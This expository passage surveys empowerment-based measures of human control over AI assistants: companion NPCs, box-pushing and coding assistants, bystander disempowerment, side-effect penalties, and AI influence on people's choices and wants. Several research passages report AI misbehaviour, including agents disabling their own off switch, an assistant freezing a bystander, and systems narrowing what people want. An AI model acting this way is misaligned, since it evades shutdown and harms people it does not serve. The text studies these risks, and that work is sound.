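The method was first applied to two pendulums whose tips were joined by an elastic tendon. Each agent could twist only its own hinge, and its empowerment measured its control over its own angle. When one agent was much stronger, it usually swung its pendulum upright and kept it there, while the tendon held the weaker agent's pendulum down. When the agents were about equally strong, both pendulums could be upright at the same time, although each agent generally had less empowerment than one that dominated its partner.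 If one agent tried to maximise its partner's empowerment instead of its own, the partner could get its pendulum upright with much less strength than it otherwise needed.

The second test used a flock of 125 agents in a standard model of collective motion, where each agent moves at a constant speed and tends to turn towards its neighbours' heading. Under these rules alone, the agents all end up going the same way, and their average empowerment over their own headings falls. When every agent also steered to maximise its own empowerment, the average stayed much higher and the flock split into two bands moving in opposite directions.

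In another version, 99 agents maximised the empowerment of one "leader". They lined up with each other, while the leader moved in the opposite direction. One possible explanation is that an agent facing the opposite way to its neighbours is like a pendulum balanced upright, because a small turn to either side determines which way they pull it round. Its actions then have a large effect on its own heading, but this doesn't mean that it can lead the others.

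The choice of sensor probably matters a lot. Shah and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier simulation in which agents tried to keep as many different views open as possible, and formed a single flock that moved together. Each agent in Shah and colleagues' simulation also chooses its next move as though the others were about to do nothing. The two bands therefore result from this particular rule, and other agents that value their freedom of movement might behave differently.

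An agent that treats others as noise also has a reason to stay away from anyone unpredictable. If Ann keeps tossing her coin, Beth can increase her empowerment by moving to a room with its own lamp. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) studied this motive in *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, using a version of the Gaussian method in which the amount of noise depends on the state.

### Influence over others and coupled empowerment

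Ann's coin-tossing affects Beth only through the lamp, but we can also measure one agent's influence on another directly. Transfer empowerment is the capacity of the channel from one agent's actions to another agent's later sensor readings:

E_T = max over p(a) of I(A; S′),

where A is the first agent's action and S′ is what the second agent later senses. If Ann can see the lamp and nothing else that Beth affects, Beth's transfer empowerment over Ann equals her own empowerment over the lamp. If Ann puts on a blindfold, the first drops to 0 and the second doesn't change.

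Transfer empowerment doesn't depend on whether the influence is welcome. A nurse and a poisoner could have the same amount over a patient.

Like ordinary empowerment, transfer empowerment measures what an agent could do. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020) contrasts it with "social influence", the mutual information between two agents' actual actions. Social influence can't exceed the entropy of either agent's actions, so it's zero if one of them always does the same thing. A lifeguard who has never had to call anyone out of the water has no social influence on the swimmers, but she has transfer empowerment over them because they would hear her if she called.

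Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, combined these quantities to control a companion in a computer game. They wanted a character that would help the player without a script for every situation. In each turn, the companion chooses the action with the highest value of

0.5 × E_P + 0.3 × E_T + 0.2 × E_C,

where E_P is the player's expected empowerment, E_C is the companion's own, and E_T is the companion's transfer empowerment over the player. Such a weighted sum is called coupled empowerment. The researchers found these weights by experiment.

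They tested the companion in a simple dungeon game with a horizon of two steps. When an enemy was about to shoot the player, the companion killed it, because a dead player has no empowerment. When the player walked down a corridor, the companion followed to keep its influence on the player. Had it maximised only its own empowerment, which was low in the corridor, it would have stayed in the middle of a room. It also tried not to stand in the player's way. When both were in danger, it saved itself first if the player would only be hurt, and sacrificed itself if the player would otherwise die.

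At first, the companion didn't protect a player with more than two health points, because she couldn't die within two steps. The fix was to have the companion assume that a character's actions fail more often as its health declines.

The second problem came from averaging over the player's policy. The companion didn't know what the player would do, so it treated all her possible actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion, and avoided standing in front of her. An added "trust" rule ignores any player action that would be likely to reduce the companion's empowerment from above zero to zero. This made the companion behave sensibly, but it also means that the companion can't recognise a player who wants to shoot it.

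The experiments are only a demonstration, because the researchers designed each scenario to test a particular duty and judged the behaviour themselves. They suggest that coupling brings the player's goals into the companion's decisions. But the formula contains only her options, so the companion would protect her from an enemy even if she wanted to lose.

The weights can also be negative. In *Supportive and Antagonistic Behaviour in Distributed Computational Creativity via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues give a general formula for any number of agents, with a plus sign for each one the agent supports and a minus sign for each one it opposes. They point out that temporary opposition can be useful. A drawing program might show a painter only shades of grey for a while so that she learns to work without colour.

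In the hallway, Ann would support Beth by leaving her own switch alone, and would oppose her most effectively by tossing a coin to decide whether to flip it. Beth would lose just as much empowerment if Ann tossed the coin only because she liked the clicking of the switch.

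## Measuring how an assistant changes other people's control

How much empowerment Beth loses from Ann's coin-tossing depends on what Ann would otherwise have done with her switch. Beth loses 1 bit if Ann would have left it alone, but 0.53 bits if Ann would have put it up at random one time in ten. Calculating a change in empowerment therefore requires comparing the actual situation with the one that would otherwise have occurred.

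The same is true when the other agent is an AI assistant. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write a person's empowerment as E(s | π), where s is the state and π is the assistant's policy. The assistant's effect on her is then

E(s | π) − E(s | π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference policy, which describes how the assistant behaves in the other world. If the result is negative, the assistant has disempowered her.

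Most experiments on empowering assistants don't calculate this difference. Researchers train an assistant to increase a person's empowerment, then check whether she succeeds more often at some task.

### Assistants trained to empower people

An assistant that has to guess what a person wants may guess wrong. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the assistant increase the person's empowerment instead. In the paper's first example, a robot controls four doors, and a person wants to go through door C. A robot that wrongly infers that she wants B opens only B, while one that maximises her empowerment opens both B and C. Opening A or D would not increase her empowerment, because A is too small for her and D leads to the same place as C.

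They compared the two approaches on a grid where boxes trapped a simulated person who was too weak to move them. The assistant could move the boxes but couldn't see her goal. These are the results of 100 trials in which she started in the centre with a box on each side:

| Assistant | Person reached her goal | Average steps, if she did |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
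| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers it, with every cell a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises her empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

When goal inference failed, the assistant had usually put a box on top of the goal. The person then waited next to the box, which gave the assistant no new information, so neither made progress. The empowerment assistant never got stuck like this, but it took almost twice as long as an assistant with a good shortlist of goals.

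Du and colleagues then tested real people on Lunar Lander, a game where the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program could change the player's commands. Calculating empowerment was too slow, so they simulated ten random sequences of actions from the lander's current state and used the variance of its final positions as a proxy. One copilot got a small bonus for this variance on top of its reward for landing, and another got only the landing reward. Twenty people played 50 rounds with each. They landed successfully 17% of the time without the bonus and 33% with it. When the bonus had too much weight, the copilot hovered.

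The experiment is good evidence that the bonus helped people land, but weaker evidence that it gave them more control. The proxy uses variance as a rough measure of how varied the outcomes are, and it doesn't subtract the variation that the player doesn't control. A lander in a storm would get a high score even if its controls were broken. The score is also computed for the lander, which the player and the copilot steer together, so it doesn't isolate the player's control. Players' comments suggested that the copilot steadied the lander but took away some of their control over sideways movement. On a seven-point scale, they rated their own control at 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without, but the difference was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of questions.

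*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* replaced the variance with an estimate of effective empowerment, using contrastive networks like those in EELMA. On the grid, both methods eventually did about equally well with two boxes. With more boxes, the new method did much better, and the variance method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The paper also tested assistants in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated partner that imitated human players. The average scores in three kitchens were:

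| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | Variance | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The assistant trained on effective empowerment had the highest score in every kitchen, but the competition was weak, because the random assistant matched or beat the other two trained assistants in most cases. In one kitchen, the effective empowerment assistant learned to wait until its partner put an onion in an empty pot and then add another onion to the same pot, even though a second pot was nearly full. Filling the second pot would presumably have finished a dish sooner, but following the partner made the partner's choice of pot matter more.

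The same paper warns that such an assistant might discourage people from having children, because a family with a new child has fewer places to go on holiday. It also warns that a politician could use an assistant to minimise opponents' empowerment.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code for a programmer to accept or reject. Such assistants often write a long block based on a wrong assumption, which the programmer then has to fix. Ellis and colleagues wanted the assistant to write the obvious parts and stop when there was a decision to make. They prepared the training data as follows:

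1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Use a language model to calculate how probable the text after the cut is, for longer and longer stretches.
3. Keep the longest stretch whose probability is above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to suggest that stretch and then stop.

This relates to empowerment because mutual information can't exceed entropy. If the next few words are easy to predict, writing them conveys little information, so the programmer's effective empowerment is low while she writes them. An assistant that writes them for her brings her sooner to a point where her choices matter.

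However, hard-to-predict text doesn't always matter. A programmer might call a variable "total" or "result", and the program would run the same way. The assistant would stop for that choice just as it would for a choice between two algorithms. The method therefore identifies text that the assistant can safely write, but doesn't measure whether the choices left to the programmer affect what the program does.

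In simulations where another language model played the programmer, the new assistant increased the programmer's success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% compared with an assistant trained in the ordinary way. In the main test, the model that played the programmer had also written all the training programs, which probably made it easier to predict. The new assistant still did better than the alternatives when a different model played the programmer.

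Ellis and colleagues also ran a study in which 18 people spent 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. One assistant had the extra training, and the other was the same model without it, limited to short suggestions.

| | Trained to empower | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length (characters) | 43.6 | 82.2 |
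| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference was statistically significant (p = 0.015). But multiplying the number of suggestions by the acceptance rate gives only about 17 accepted suggestions per person for the trained assistant, compared with about 21 for the other. Participants may have liked the trained assistant mainly because it interrupted them less. The threshold was also much looser than in the simulations, about 6% instead of 80%, after people in a pilot study preferred the looser version. The study shows that people like an assistant that stops at the right point, but it doesn't measure how much control either assistant gave them.

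### When helping one person costs another

All of these experiments had only one person to help. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) added a bystander, someone whom the assistant affects but isn't meant to serve. In one example, an assistant keeps reserving the best meeting rooms for a manager and, as a side effect, makes it harder for the manager's colleagues to meet.

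They first define the bystander's total empowerment over an episode, under an assistant policy π, as

J(π) = average of Σ γᵗ E(sₜ; π), summed over the time steps t,

where E is her effective empowerment over a fixed horizon and γ is a discount factor. The sum matters because the assistant affects her in two ways. It changes what her actions can do in each situation, and it changes which situations she gets into. Her disempowerment is then

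D = J(π_ref) − J(π).

If D is positive, the assistant has disempowered her relative to the reference policy. The user, the bystander and the surroundings follow the same rules in both worlds, so any difference comes from the assistant.

Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when this happens. They call an action a local trade-off if it increases the user's present and future empowerment and decreases the bystander's, compared with what the reference policy would do. The assistant disempowers the bystander if it chooses such actions often enough for her losses to outweigh any gains from its other actions. Suppose it makes ten more of these choices than the reference assistant, and each reduces her empowerment by at least 0.1 bits. If its other actions increase her empowerment by at most 0.6 bits, she ends up disempowered. The proof mostly adds up the bystander's gains and losses,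 and it does not use the user's gain. The theorem is still useful for identifying situations where an assistant might disempower a bystander, such as a narrow hallway that the assistant can block.

Yang and colleagues tested this in Disempower-Grid, a set of small simulated worlds with walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each follow a planned path to a goal, and a new goal appears when they reach it. Neither can move the boxes. Depending on the condition, the assistant either has a body and moves the boxes next to it, or has no body and can move any box. They generated 100 five-by-five layouts for each condition, measured empowerment over three steps, and used an assistant that acts at random as the baseline.

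| Assistant's objective | Layouts in which it disempowered the bystander |
|---|---|
| Maximise the user's empowerment | 27% to 56% |
| Infer the user's goal and help him reach it | 49% to 96% |

Assistants that pursued the user's empowerment generally did less damage to the bystander than assistants that pursued his goal, possibly because keeping the user's options open means keeping clear the passages that the bystander also uses. More capable assistants didn't always disempower her more often.

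These percentages don't show how common the problem would be elsewhere. The program that generates the layouts starts the user in a cramped position with boxes around him, which gives the assistant a reason to move them. It puts the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest path, so she starts with a clear path that the assistant can block. The space is also very small for three agents, at five by five cells. And since any positive D counts as disempowerment, the percentages don't show how much control the bystander lost.

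In one condition, the assistant could also freeze the bystander for four steps. In a layout that Yang and colleagues describe in detail, it froze her more often as training went on, although its only objective was the user's empowerment. This was probably because a moving bystander gets in the user's way unpredictably, and the calculation treats her movements as noise. Ann's switch had the same effect on Beth, but Beth had no way to freeze Ann.

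### Adding the bystander to the objective

Yang and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, maximising the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, in 110 layouts that differed only in the locations of the goal and of a key the agents had to pick up first. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. That rate is much higher than in the main experiment, but the layouts all shared the same hallway, so they are more like variations of one case than separate cases.

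With the joint objective, the bystander's empowerment rose during training in about half of the 106 layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest. She also reached her goals more often, but the user reached his less often than when the assistant served only him. In one layout that Yang and colleagues examined more closely, both people still did better than with a random assistant. Whether the user's loss is a fault depends on what he is entitled to, and he arguably had no claim to any advantage that came from blocking someone else's hallway.

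A simple sum also allows large gains for one person to make up for another's losses. Heitzig and Potham prefer a total that gives more weight to people with little power:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over the people,

where I is each person's individual power and ξ controls how strongly the total favours the weaker ones. Take ξ = 1, and suppose the user and the bystander have 2 bits each, so that P is 1. An assistant then raises the user to 5 bits and lowers the bystander to 1. The sum rises from 4 to 6, but P falls to 0.91. In fact, no gain for the user, however large, could make up for the bystander's lost bit. Some people will find this too strict, especially if the bystander would have accepted the loss in exchange for a small payment.

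### Penalties based on the assistant's own options

Researchers were already comparing two worlds to stop AI agents from causing unwanted side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward whenever it makes states harder to reach than they would have been:

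penalty = (1/N) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0), summed over all N states x.

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state used for comparison, and R(s; x) is how easily the agent can get from s to x. If we ignore how long that takes, R(s; x) is the probability that the agent ever reaches x.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, use a set of extra reward functions instead of states. As *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) restates it, the penalty for action a in state s is

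penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|, summed over the extra reward functions i,

where Qᵢ is the most of reward i that the agent could still collect after the action, and a₀ is a baseline action such as doing nothing. Surprisingly, the extra rewards can be random. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that agents with random extra rewards still did their main task in small test worlds and avoided side effects that nobody had listed. A factory robot that breaks a machine, for example, becomes worse at almost anything it might later want to do with that machine. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* notes some practical limits: somebody has to calculate the best possible performance on every extra reward, and there is no principled way to decide how much weight the penalty should have.

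Heitzig and Potham point out that both penalties are calculated from the agent's perspective rather than a human's. Suppose a robot pushes a wedge under Beth's door while she is inside. The robot can remove the wedge at any time, so if we ignore travel time, it can still reach every state it could reach before, and the reachability penalty is zero. But if it never removes the wedge, Beth's empowerment over her location falls from 1 bit to 0.

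We could fix this by calculating reachability for Beth with the robot's policy held fixed. Reachability would still differ from empowerment, as Yang and colleagues emphasise, because a person may reach a state without her own actions having any effect on whether she does. If the robot carries Beth to every room in turn, whatever she does, she is sure to reach each of them, but she has no empowerment over where she is at any given time.

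In other cases, a loss shows up in reachability but not in empowerment. Suppose Beth is in a hall with doors to a kitchen and a study, and only the kitchen is unlocked. The robot locks the kitchen and unlocks the study. She can still be in one of two places, so her empowerment is still 1 bit. The reachability penalty, calculated for Beth, is ⅓, because she can no longer reach one of the three rooms. Krakovna and colleagues made this objection to penalising lost empowerment, using the example of an agent that destroys a dish of sushi and puts a vase in its place.

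The two penalties also treat gains differently. Attainable utility preservation penalises any change, so if we calculated it for Beth, the robot would be penalised as much for giving her a key as for taking one away. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, an agent could disable its own off switch. Agents penalised only for losing options disabled it, because staying on gave them more options than the baseline, in which they would have been switched off. Agents penalised for any change left the switch alone. Penalising gains therefore makes sense when measuring the options of an agent that might gain too much power, but much less sense when measuring the options of the people it is supposed to help.

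### What would have happened otherwise?

The choice of reference can matter as much as the choice of measure. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines for their penalties and found a problem with each:

- **The starting state.** In a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because once the customer eats it, the starting state is out of reach.
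- **The world in which the agent never acts.** The agent earned its reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. It then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without it.
- **The world in which the agent does nothing in place of its latest action.** This removed both problems, provided that the calculation also looked ahead to delayed effects. But if the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing for a moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car then carries no penalty, since the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway.

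Such baselines affect behaviour because the agent tries to avoid the penalty. Yang and colleagues use their reference only to measure what an assistant has done, so these incentives don't matter unless someone trains an assistant on D. But the choice of reference can still change the value of D, and even its sign.

Suppose a robot fetches things for Ann with a trolley, which blocks Beth's door if it stands in the doorway. Each minute the doorway is either clear, which gives Beth 1 bit, or blocked, which gives her 0. Consider two buildings. In the first, the trolley starts out beside the doorway, and in the second, it starts out in the doorway. If nobody moves it, it stays where it is. A robot that acts at random leaves the doorway clear half the time. The trained robot leaves it clear 80% of the time in the first building and 20% of the time in the second. Beth's average empowerment and her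 disempowerment D, in bits per minute, are:

| | Trolley starts beside the doorway | Trolley starts in the doorway |
|---|---|---|
| No robot | 1 | 0 |
| Random robot | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Trained robot | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| D, compared with the random robot | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| D, compared with no robot | 0.2 | −0.2 |

In both buildings, the sign of D depends on the reference. In the first, the trained robot looks helpful because the random one is worse for Beth, although she would be better off with no robot. In the second, the trained robot gives her some freedom that she wouldn't have without a robot, but it looks harmful because a random robot would have cleared the doorway more often by accident.

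Comparing the robot with one that acts at random keeps the robot's body in the world, and so isolates the effect of what the robot has learned. But a robot that acts at random isn't a realistic alternative for someone buying one. If Beth wants to know whether to object to the robot's arrival, the right comparison is with no robot. If the building's manager has already decided to get one and is choosing between two models, it makes more sense to compare them with each other. Another possible reference is a robot that is switched off, which differs from no robot because it can still block a doorway. When these references give different results, the claim that the robot disempowered Beth is incomplete unless it specifies which one was used.

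### How the bystander's behaviour enters the calculation

Yang and colleagues define disempowerment using effective empowerment, which depends on what the bystander actually does, and this can give strange results when she plans sensibly. Suppose Beth can get to work by a left or a right corridor, and takes the left one unless it is blocked. After she sets out, a robot blocks one of the two at random, and she takes the other. Her turn then perfectly predicts which corridor she ends up in, so her effective empowerment is 1 bit. If the robot does nothing, she always goes left, and her effective empowerment is 0. By this definition, a robot that does nothing has disempowered her by 1 bit compared with one that blocks a corridor at random.

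The experiments avoid this problem because their estimates don't follow the definition exactly. To estimate the bystander's empowerment in a state, the program tries each of her possible first actions equally often. Everyone else moves at random in that step, and everyone, including her, does so in the remaining steps. The program then calculates how much information her first action gives about her final position.

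This estimate is neither effective empowerment nor channel capacity, and it can be much lower than channel capacity. For example, an agent that can only step left or right on a line can reach four places in three steps, so its empowerment is 2 bits. If only the first step counts as the agent's choice and the other two are random, the estimate is 0.31 bits. This may not matter for comparing two assistants, as long as the estimate is too low by a similar amount for both.

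A more serious problem is that the assistant also moves at random during the estimate. Its trained policy therefore affects the result only through the situations it gets people into, not through how it would respond to what they do next. Suppose a robot stands near Beth's door and steps into the doorway whenever she approaches. She has no way out, but her estimated score is the same as if the robot had started in the same place and moved at random. The measure can therefore miss this kind of deliberate obstruction, even though it detects accidental ones, such as a box left in a hallway.

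Yang and colleagues also assume that the bystander doesn't learn from experience. She can plan a path around a box, but she never learns that the assistant tends to block the hallway. A real person might notice that the assistant brings its trolley past at nine every morning, and start leaving five minutes earlier. The measured loss would then be too high. Heitzig and Potham's model of human behaviour allows for some of this learning, because people in it can respond to what the robot has done in the past, though not to a policy they haven't observed.

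What a person learns can also make their loss of control worse than an estimate shows. After finding the doorway blocked for a month, Beth may stop trying to go out. If the robot then moves the trolley away for good, an estimate that weights all her actions equally will show a full recovery, even if she never goes near the door again.

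## When another agent changes choices rather than options

The robot changed Beth's habits by accident, but a friend, an advertiser or a chatbot can change them on purpose, just by talking to her. Such a change doesn't affect her empowerment, because empowerment is a maximum over everything she could choose.

Suppose a woman can put her savings into any of four funds, and an adviser suggests one of them. The adviser suggests each fund equally often. She follows the suggestion 90% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among the other three. Her empowerment over where the money goes is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, with or without the adviser. But if we treat the suggestion as the input and her choice as the output, we get

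I(advice; choice) = 2 − h(0.1) − 0.1 log₂ 3 = 2 − 0.47 − 0.16 = 1.37 bits.

Before we hear the advice, our uncertainty about her choice is 2 bits. Afterwards, we still don't know whether she will follow it (0.47 bits) or which other fund she will pick if she doesn't (0.16 bits on average). She can still choose any fund, but the adviser mostly determines which one she picks.

Effective empowerment depends on how she chooses, but it doesn't distinguish the adviser's influence from her own preferences. Her choices are spread evenly over the funds because the suggestions are, so her effective empowerment is also 2 bits. It would fall to 0.63 bits if the adviser always suggested the same fund, or if she had studied the funds herself and chosen her favourite 90% of the time.

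The 1.37 bits also don't depend on whether the advice is good. A teacher who explains which fund suits her and a swindler who earns a commission get the same score if she follows their advice equally often.

### Measuring influence on choices

Some researchers have used this kind of influence as a reward. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained artificial agents to affect what other agents do. In terms of our example, the adviser's reward for a suggestion m is

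c = Σ p(a | m) log₂ [p(a) after m / p(a) on average], summed over the choices a,

where p(a | m) is the probability of choice a after suggestion m. The average covers the other suggestions that the adviser could have made in the same situation. If the suggestion hardly changes her choice, the reward is close to zero. Averaged over many suggestions, it equals the mutual information, which is 1.37 bits for our adviser.

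Jaques and colleagues tested the influence reward in two games where agents collect apples and do better as a group if they cooperate. Groups with it collected more apples in both games. In one run, an agent learned to move only when it was going for an apple, so another agent that couldn't see the apple could tell from the movement that there was one.

In a second experiment, the agents could also send each other messages. Jaques and colleagues compared 100 training set-ups for each game and found that agents that were more influenced by messages tended to earn more reward themselves. The correlation was 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other. This suggests the messages were useful to the agents that received them, as we would expect if an agent learns to ignore messages that don't help it.

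Jaques and colleagues point out that their agents met repeatedly, so a liar would have lost its influence, and that this may not hold when agents meet only once. The swindler's customers are in a worse position than those agents because a swindler can find a new customer every day, and even a regular customer may need ten years to find out that a fund was a bad choice. Jaques and colleagues also warn that agents may be able to influence each other through their ordinary actions in uncooperative ways. Shah and colleagues note that the reward doesn't depend on whether the influence benefits either side.

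A swindler who always suggests the same fund scores 0 bits, even though 90% of customers buy it, just like the lifeguard who has never had to call anyone out of the water. One solution is to compare the customers' choices with what they would have done without an adviser. If they would have chosen evenly among the four funds, the same formula gives 1.37 bits again. The result depends on the reference used for comparison, as it did for the robot in the doorway.

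Plasticity, which measures how much an agent's observations influence its actions, doesn't solve the problem either. If the woman observes only the advice, her plasticity equals the adviser's influence on her, by the mirror relationship in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*. Plasticity is more useful if we measure each source of information separately. Suppose she used to read the funds' annual reports and now listens only to the adviser. The reports' influence on her choices has fallen to zero, which might be a warning sign. But people also stop reading reports when they find an adviser they have good reason to trust.

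### Did she get what she wanted?

To tell the teacher from the swindler, we need to know what the woman was trying to do. Suppose she is saving for a house, a pension, school fees or emergencies, and a different fund suits each purpose. She can't tell which is which without help. Her goal-attainment capability for each purpose is the probability that she would pick the right fund if that were her goal. If she still follows 90% of suggestions, the results are:

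| Adviser | Empowerment (bits) | Information from advice to choice (bits) | Chance of the right fund | Individual power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always suggests the right fund | 2 | 1.37 | 90% | 1.70 |
| Suggests a fund at random | 2 | 1.37 | 25% | −2.00 |
| Always suggests a wrong fund | 2 | 1.37 | 3.3% | −7.81 |

Individual power (here with ζ = 2) gives the three advisers different scores because it depends on what she would actually do, so the model of her behaviour has to include her trust in the adviser. Heitzig and Potham's model allows for this because it can include what people know about an AI system, what they expect of others and how far they fall short of perfect rationality. But a modeller who assumed she would recognise bad advice would score all three advisers about equally.

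Capability could also measure dependence. Suppose a man has used a navigation app for so long that he has forgotten the streets of his own town. With the app, he can get anywhere he could before, so his capability hasn't changed. If we calculate it again with the app switched off, it is much lower, and the difference shows how much he depends on the app.

But measuring capability doesn't detect an adviser who changes the goal. Suppose the woman comes in to save for school fees, and the adviser talks her into wanting a sports car and then helps her buy one. Her individual power is unchanged, because she would still be just as capable of saving for school fees if she wanted to, and she has also got what she now wants.

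### AI systems that change what people want

In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that AI systems could change people's choices on a large scale without anybody intending it. Many AI safety researchers aim for systems that do what people intend. Mitelut and colleagues object that intentions aren't fixed, because people form them partly in response to the world around them, which increasingly includes AI systems. A system that looks for actions people will approve of could succeed either by giving them what they want or by making their wants simpler and easier to satisfy. The second may take less work than curing a disease or ending a conflict. Mitelut and colleagues conclude that people would gradually lose control of their future even if the system told no lies and sought no power for itself.

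People might not notice if another agent changed their choices. Psychologists distinguish the feeling of being in control, called the sense of agency, from actual control. On one standard theory, the brain predicts the result of each action and compares it with what happens, and the action feels like ours if they match. You notice when somebody else lifts your arm because you didn't predict the movement. But if somebody changes your goal, you still plan, act and see the result you expected, so nothing feels wrong. This is a reason not to rely on people's own ratings of control, like those in the Lunar Lander study.

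Mitelut and colleagues are less convincing when they link agency to unpredictability. They suggest that a system that could predict more than, say, 30% of a person's future choices would pre-empt her agency. But when a person has two options, a coin toss predicts her choice half the time. And a friend who knows that you always order tea has no power over your order unless he uses that knowledge to change it.

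Their formal definition treats agency as having good goals available in the future and the means to reach them. Each goal g has a value f(g), which combines how much it would contribute to a person's long-term well-being and how able she is to achieve it. Her total agency is

F = Σ f(gᵢ), summed over her goals i.

A simple total would let a large gain in one goal make up for the loss of another. They therefore score an action by

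K = Σ Uᵢ f′(gᵢ),

where f′(gᵢ) is the value of goal i after the action. Uᵢ is 1 if the goal has kept or gained value, and some other weight if it has lost value. The AI system should choose the action with the highest sum of expected human approval and K, with K covering everyone whom the action affects. They want the weights to be able to rule out some losses of agency whatever the economic gain.

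The formula doesn't quite do this, because the weight multiplies what is left of a goal rather than what was lost. Suppose a woman has three goals worth 4 each, so doing nothing scores 12, and the weight for a damaged goal is −5. An action that raises one goal to 10 and reduces another to 1 scores 10 + 4 − 5 = 9, which is worse than doing nothing. But if the action reduces the second goal to 0, it scores 10 + 4 + 0 = 14, which is better. Applying the weight to the amount lost would fix this. The harder problem is f itself, since somebody has to decide which goals are good for her.

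Mitelut and colleagues also ran three simulations in which a person repeatedly chooses among four actions. In the first, the actions give rewards of 1, 4, 10 and 100, with probabilities of 100%, 25%, 10% and 1%, so the average reward is 1 for each. The person picks at random, and an AI system learns from what it observes. It should rank the actions equally, but at any given moment its estimates for the riskier ones are likely to be too high or too low. Over ten runs of 10,000 steps, it ranked the first action best 23% of the time, the second 28%, the third 31% and the fourth 18%.

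In the second simulation, the value that the person places on each action drifts at random, and she keeps choosing all four about equally often. The third adds an AI system that recommends the action it expects her to value most, and each recommendation slightly raises the value she places on that action. Each increase is 1/200 the size of the random influence, but she ends up choosing one action almost every time. The effect is weaker when the AI system knows only her original values. A hard limit on how far the system can shift her values largely preserves the variety in her choices.

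The figure of 1/200 makes this result look more surprising than it is. Random steps mostly cancel out, so 10,000 steps of size 1 typically add up to about 100, while 10,000 nudges of size 1/200 in the same direction add up to 50. The simulation also assumes that every recommendation makes an action more attractive and that the person never gets bored or changes advisers. It shows how a small but consistent influence could narrow somebody's choices, but it is not good evidence for Mitelut and colleagues' much stronger claim that AI systems will necessarily do this.

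The simulated person can still choose any of the four actions at the end, so her empowerment over which action she takes is 2 bits throughout. She has lost variety in what she chooses, though Mitelut and colleagues describe this as a loss of options. The same could happen to someone who tries four restaurants and finds she loves one. The simulated person also earned more reward with the AI system than without it, though partly because the system had raised the value of what it recommended.

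A reader of a forum summary of *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* objected that people value having good options, so an AI system that learned human values would learn to preserve them. The reply was that human values are too flexible for this to be safe, so agency needs separate protection. The objection seems right for a system that learns people's values accurately and doesn't affect them, but it is weaker for one that keeps learning from people it has already influenced, since they may have come to care less about their options.

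Mitelut and colleagues call for a new field, which they name agency foundations, and propose four topics for it:

- games in which an almost all-powerful agent has to help or play with weaker ones without harming them,
- how AI systems represent other agents and their ability to act,
- formal versions of human rights, which an AI system could check its actions against, and
- learning what people want from their brain activity as well as their behaviour.

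They suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a practical starting point, because nobody could calculate the effects of every action on everyone's future agency. The last topic is awkward for them because a system that could read people's wants from their brains would also be better able to change those wants. They acknowledge this risk and want researchers to find out how accurately a system could predict wants this way.

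### The satisfaction floor

Capability and Mitelut and colleagues' f both depend on what a person would do in situations that may never arise. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a quantity that we can estimate from records of what people actually did. It is a lower bound on goal revelation, the information that the course of events gives about which goal a person was pursuing. They call it the satisfaction floor, and it needs two statistics:

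- **Efficacy (P)** is the fraction of interactions in which people achieve the goal they were pursuing.
- **Specificity (K)** is the average number of goals on the list that an interaction satisfies, whether or not anybody was pursuing them.

If there are N goals on the list, K/N is the probability that an interaction satisfies a goal picked at random. The bound is

goal revelation ≥ P log₂ [P / (K/N)] + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P) / (1 − K/N)].

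The right-hand side measures how far the success rate is from chance. Unlike the floor based on individual power, it works even if one course of events can satisfy several goals.

For example, suppose people visit a bank's website for one of 16 purposes and succeed 80% of the time. An average visit satisfies two of the 16 purposes, so K/N is 0.125 and the floor is 1.72 bits out of a possible 4. If a redesign of the site cuts the success rate to 50% without changing K, the floor falls to 0.60 bits. At a success rate of 12.5%, people do no better than chance and the floor is zero.

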